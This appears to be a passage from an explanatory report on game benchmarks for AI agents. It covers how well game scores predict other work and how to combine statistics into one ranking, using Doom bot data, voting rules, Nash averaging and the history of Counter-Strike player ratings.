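A game score could predict results in the same game under other conditions, in other games, or in work unrelated to games. The evidence for each of these predictions is weaker than for the one before.

Within one game, mini-game results predict match results fairly well. In RTSGameBench, the eight models' average win rates in the easiest mini-games and in the easiest duels have a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.79. Individual mini-games are less reliable predictors. Across all eight models at the easiest level, the correlation between fighting alongside an ally and performance in two-against-two matches is only 0.5, although Kim and colleagues note that the same model did best at both.

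In Game Arena, correlations between games range from 0.16 to 0.62. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness but came sixth in ASIWorld, which used a different harness and much longer tasks.

There are few figures on work outside games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that the abilities their games require apply directly to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response, but they don't test this. ARC Prize is more cautious and warns that its puzzles have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

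OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, while the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%. Someone who had seen only the game results would probably have expected a much larger improvement at computer work. The 7-point rise understates the progress, though, because GPT-6 Astra also finished the computer tasks in about half the time.

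GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of why a low score can mislead. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on puzzle games that ordinary people can finish. The harness accounted for part of the gap, but even with the model's reasoning preserved, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

Two models from one company can't show how well game scores predict performance on other work. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so scores on almost any two tests will rise together over the years. To find out whether games measure something useful that other tests miss, researchers would need to compare many models released at about the same time, each with a harness that suits it. They could then check whether game scores and ordinary mathematics or programming scores together predict performance at work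 better than the ordinary scores alone.

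## Combining several statistics into one ranking

A profile shows how agents differ, but ranking them requires deciding how much each statistic counts. One simple method is to rank the bots on each statistic and add up the ranks. The table applies this method to Track 1 of the 2017 Doom contest, using the totals from Wydmuch and colleagues. Rank 1 goes to the highest value for shooting precision and the lowest for suicides, deaths and damage taken. DoomNet and Turmio both died 280 times, so they share the average of ranks 4 and 5.

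| Bot (in order of frags) | Precision | Suicides | Deaths | Damage taken | Sum of all four | Sum without damage taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 13 |
| Arnold2 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Axon | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| TBoy | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| F1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| YanShi | 7 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| DoomNet | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
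| Turmio | 4 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 | 20.5 | 16.5 |
| AlphaDoom | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 21 | 16 |

With all four columns, Marvin comes first with 14 and Axon second with 15, while Arnold2, the most accurate bot, is eighth with 24. When the damage-taken column is removed, F1 comes first with 11, Marvin drops to fourth with 13 and Arnold2 rises to a tie for fifth.

Every bot took about the same damage per death, so damage taken and deaths measure nearly the same thing, and including both columns counts survival twice. Adding ranks still involves choosing weights, because each column included gives more weight to whatever it measures. Even the three-column sum counts suicides twice, in their own column and among the deaths.

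None of these columns counts kills, so TBoy comes last in both sums despite finishing fourth on frags. If we replace damage taken with kills, Arnold2 moves up from eighth to third. Ranking also discards the size of each difference. F1 died one fewer time than Arnold2, and Marvin died 60 fewer times than YanShi, but each gap counts as one rank.

### Independence of clones

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the result for the others. Summing ranks fails this test. Suppose the organisers had entered two more copies of DoomNet and used the three-column sum. Axon would have come first with 14, ahead of the three DoomNets with 14.5 each and F1 with 15. The copies would have pushed F1 down two places on both precision and deaths, but Axon down two places only on precision.

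Elo ratings have the same weakness. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), agent A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Damage taken poses a different problem, because it duplicates a statistic instead of a bot. If the bots are candidates and the statistics are voters, independence of clones deals only with extra candidates. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) points out that ignoring extra voters would go against the purpose of voting, since two people with the same opinion should count as two. A rule can therefore be independent of clones and still count survival twice.

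Some methods also ignore duplicate tests, but they are guaranteed to do so only when the copies are exact. Damage taken nearly duplicates deaths, but the two columns rank DoomNet, Turmio and AlphaDoom in slightly different orders. Even with duplicates removed, we would still have to decide whether survival should count as much as precision.

### Treating statistics as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking agents with voting rules, treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. A voting rule needs only these rankings, so nobody has to convert deaths and percentages to a common scale.

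Adding ranks is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Other rules compare candidates two at a time. A candidate that wins a majority of votes against each of the others is called a Condorcet winner.

These approaches can disagree. In Lanctot and colleagues' example, agents A, B and C compete in five sports. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival in most events. But the Borda count gives an agent a point for each opponent it beats in each event, so A and C tie with six points each.

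Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Using precision, suicides and deaths as the voters in Track 1:

- F1 beats Axon on precision and suicides.
- Axon beats DoomNet on suicides and deaths.
- DoomNet beats F1 on precision and deaths.

This is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though each statistic gives a consistent order. All three bots beat each of the other six, including Marvin.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer a rule called maximal lotteries, which can handle cycles. It gives each candidate a probability of winning, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in the pairwise votes. F1, Axon and DoomNet would each get a probability of one third, effectively tying for first place. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation. Marvin would then come fourth, because it beats all five remaining bots.

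Maximal lotteries are independent of clones and always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. They also have population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of tasks produce the same winner, combining the groups doesn't change it. Of the nine rules that Lanctot and colleagues compared, only maximal lotteries had all three properties.

But repeated statistics still count as extra votes. F1, Axon and DoomNet no longer share first place if we add damage taken. Marvin and Axon now win or tie every comparison, so the rule no longer ranks F1 above Marvin.

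Voting rules also ignore the size of a win. DoomNet beats F1 on precision by 29.7% to 29.5%. That gap could easily be due to luck, but without that difference there would be no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that scores may contain useful information that rankings lose.

One study tested voting rules on records of people playing Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. It ranked players using about 28,000 games, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's method, which scores candidates by their pairwise wins, predicted results better than Elo, while the Borda count did worse than Elo.

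### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which gives no extra weight to duplicate agents or tasks. The method treats an evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. When agents compete directly, each player chooses an agent, or a mixture of agents, to do well against the other's choice.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. It then scores each agent by its average result against the equilibrium mixture.

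Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Each agent's average win rate is 50%, and the Nash equilibrium gives each a weight of one third. If we add a copy of C, B's average win rate rises to 66%, because it now has two opponents it nearly always beats, while A's falls to 34%. Nash averaging splits C's third between C and its copy, so the agents still tie.

Beating weak opponents does not raise an agent's score if those opponents have no weight in the equilibrium. An agent with better than even odds against every other agent gets all the weight, and the other agents' scores then depend only on their results against it. In Game Arena's poker contest, where GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against every opponent, large wins over GPT-5 mini would not have improved any agent's ranking.

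When agents take tests instead of playing each other, one player chooses agents and the other chooses the tests on which those agents do worst. The scores need a common scale, so we can apply the method to precision, suicides and deaths by giving the worst bot in each Track 1 column 0 and the best 1. The equilibrium puts 48% of the weight on suicides, 52% on deaths and none on precision. F1 and Marvin tie for first with 0.66, and Arnold2 comes seventh with 0.30.

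Adding damage taken to the statistics doesn't break the tie for first. Damage taken replaces deaths in the equilibrium instead of increasing the total weight on survival, so suicides and damage taken get about 50% each. Nash averaging therefore handles this near-duplicate of deaths much better than adding ranks does. But it gives precision no weight and puts AlphaDoom, which came last on frags, in third place.

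Lanctot and colleagues found the same problem with larger sets of tests. When they applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, it used only four of the games and produced a four-way tie for first. After they added human results and an agent that played at random, it again used four games, but only one was from the original four.

They also object to ignoring repeated tasks, because an evaluator may want to give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method takes this control away from the user and that its focus on the hardest tests doesn't suit every purpose. They see it as an advantage that users can include easy tests and weak agents without distorting the result. In their Atari analysis, humans tied with the best programs, and they took this as a sign that the collection had too many games that suited the programs.

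Nash averaging is closely related to maximal lotteries. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes it as a rediscovery of that voting rule, extended to payoffs other than votes.

### A game with three players

Liu and colleagues extend this approach to language models, where an evaluation often compares two models' answers to the same prompt. They use three imaginary players, one of whom chooses a prompt. The other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it.

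If the king's answer is much better, the king gets 1, the rebel gets −1 and the prompt player gets 1. If two different models give equally good answers, everyone gets 0. The rebel also loses a point for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player therefore looks for prompts that separate the models, while the test player in Nash averaging looks for hard tests. In Doom, the prompt player would score almost nothing by choosing a damage-per-death column, because it hardly separates the bots.

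A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other players kept their equilibrium choices. Three-player games can have many equilibria, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule starts with equal weight on every option, so copies of an option inflate its starting weight. If the options are A, B and two extra copies of B, then B starts with three-quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues use a measure that accounts for copies, so that A and B start with half each.

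They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. With 250 extra prompts, Gemini's Elo ranking fell considerably, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500 extra prompts.

This shows that the method resists exact copies, but not that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model. Gemini judged its own answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured them. They offer no guarantee for near-copies, although these changed the rankings only gradually in their tests. The ratings also depended heavily on a few prompts that separated the top models.

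The table compares the methods. The entry on cycles for the three-player game is an inference from how equilibria work.

| Method | Main assumption | Repeated tests | Weak opponents | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ranks (Borda) | Only the order on each test matters | Count again | Copies of a weak agent can change the order of the others | Gives an order anyway |
| Maximal lotteries | Only pairwise majorities and their margins matter | Count again | Don't affect comparisons between other agents | Agents in the cycle can share first place |
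| Nash averaging | Scores are comparable, and the hardest tests matter most | Exact copies have no effect | Usually get no weight | Agents in the cycle can tie |
| Three-player game | The judge is reliable, and tests should separate the best models | Exact copies have no effect | Usually get little or no weight | Several agents can share the weight |

### How Counter-Strike ratings changed

People who rate human players in the shooter Counter-Strike have faced the same problem. Two teams of five play a series of rounds. One team tries to plant and detonate a bomb and the other tries to stop it, and either can also win by killing all its opponents. A player killed in a round stays out until the next one.

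K/D ratio was an early way to compare players. Dust2.in reports that HLTV, a Counter-Strike news and statistics site, introduced Rating 1.0 in 2010 to improve on it. According to Xenopoulos, Doraiswamy and Silva (2020), in *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike*, the formula was:

rating = (kill rating + 0.7 × survival rating + multiple-kill rating) / 2.7

A player with ratings of 1.3 for kills, 0.8 for survival and 1.2 for multiple kills would score 1.13. Two of the three parts count kills, and together they make up 74% of the weight. The formula therefore counts kills twice, much as the four-column Doom ranking counts survival twice.

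Analysts have also tried KAST, the share of rounds in which a player gets a kill or an assist, survives, or takes part in a "trade" (roughly, a quick exchange of kills). Xenopoulos and colleagues note that a player could get a perfect KAST score by avoiding fights for the entire match. Average damage per round doesn't reward avoiding fights, but it counts damage to a poorly equipped opponent the same as damage to a well-armed one.

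Xenopoulos and colleagues instead valued actions by how much they changed a team's chance of winning the round. They used recordings of 4,682 professional matches, containing more than 70 million events. Their model estimated each side's chance of winning from the map, the time elapsed in the round, the value of each side's equipment, the players and health remaining, the state of the bomb and the players' distance from the bomb sites.

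Under Win Probability Added (WPA), a player who damages an opponent gains the resulting change in their team's chance of winning, and the victim loses the same amount. If a shot raises the chance from 40% to 65%, the attacker gains 0.25 and the victim loses 0.25. A similar shot in a round that is nearly won might raise the chance from 95% to 97%, so the attacker would gain only 0.02. A player's WPA is the total of these changes divided by the number of rounds played.

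Xenopoulos and colleagues found that WPA was consistent and measured something that existing ratings didn't. Consistency matters because a rating based largely on luck would also differ from existing ones. But WPA only credits damage, so a player who helps by blinding an opponent or holding a useful position gets no direct credit.

HLTV adopted a similar idea in Rating 3.0, launched in August 2025. Dust2.us' *HLTV launches Rating 3.0* describes its main new component, Round Swing, which measures how each kill changes a team's chance of winning. Round Swing divides credit for a kill between the player who finished the victim, those who damaged the victim earlier and teammates who assisted with flash grenades. In Doom, whoever finishes the victim gets the whole frag.

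HLTV changed the weights about two months later. Dust2.us' *HLTV releases update for Rating 3.0* reports that Round Swing fell from 40% of the rating to 33%, while kills rose from 12% to 25%. HLTV also reduced the weights of KAST and multiple kills because they overlapped with kills. It recalculated older matches before its yearly awards, according to Dust2.in's *HLTV adjusts rating 3.0*, so players' ratings for the same matches could change.

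Other companies made similar changes in 2026. In February, Leetify (2026) reduced the reward for winning a final one-against-one fight after critics complained that its rating depended too much on such wins. The gaming platform FACEIT introduced its own version of Round Swing in April, as Steward (2026) reported in *FACEIT Introduces a New Rating System for Season 8*.

Small changes to weights can affect who comes first. In November 2026, 24 Канал's *Розрив у 0,01 пункта* (2026) reported that Danil "donk" Kryshkovets had overtaken Mathieu "ZywOo" Herbaut on HLTV's list for the year, by 1.37 to 1.36. Donk had played 156 maps and ZywOo 176.

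Counter-Strike analysts can use round results to estimate how much a kill helps win a round. They still have to make some choices, as HLTV's revision shows, but they can check their weights against those results. A Doom deathmatch has no result separate from the frags, so organisers who wanted to weigh kills differently would first have to decide what else a good bot should achieve.

### Whether to rank at all

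One response is to publish the statistics separately and let readers weight them for their own purposes. Aim may matter most to someone choosing a practice opponent, for example, while someone studying survival might look mainly at deaths. HLTV has moved partly in this direction. *HLTV Is Expanding Counter-Strike 2 Player Stats Beyond Individual Performance* (Kicevski, 2026) describes new statistics for players in different roles and filters for the equipment available to them, published on the same site as the overall rating.

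Without weights, however, a profile lets us rank few pairs of bots. We can say that one bot is better than another only if it is at least as good on every statistic and better on at least one. In Track 1, applying this rule to precision, suicides and deaths rules out Turmio, YanShi and TBoy as the best bot but leaves the other six. AlphaDoom is among the six although it finished last on frags, behind fourth-placed TBoy.

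Contest organisers need a single ranking to award prizes, and buyers need one to choose an agent. If evaluators don't provide a ranking, readers will make their own, perhaps by adding up the columns without noticing that two of them measure almost the same thing. Entrants also need to know the ranking rule before they build their bots. The Doom organisers announced that frags would decide the order and later published the other statistics, which gave them a winner and let readers examine how each bot played.

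Lanctot and colleagues cite a guideline that "Aggregation decisions should be clearly explained". Evaluators could also report how the order changes when they remove a column or change its weight. In Track 1, this would show readers that first place in the rank sum depends on whether damage taken counts separately from deaths. A buyer who cares about survival might then choose Marvin, and one who mainly wants accurate shooting might choose Arnold2.
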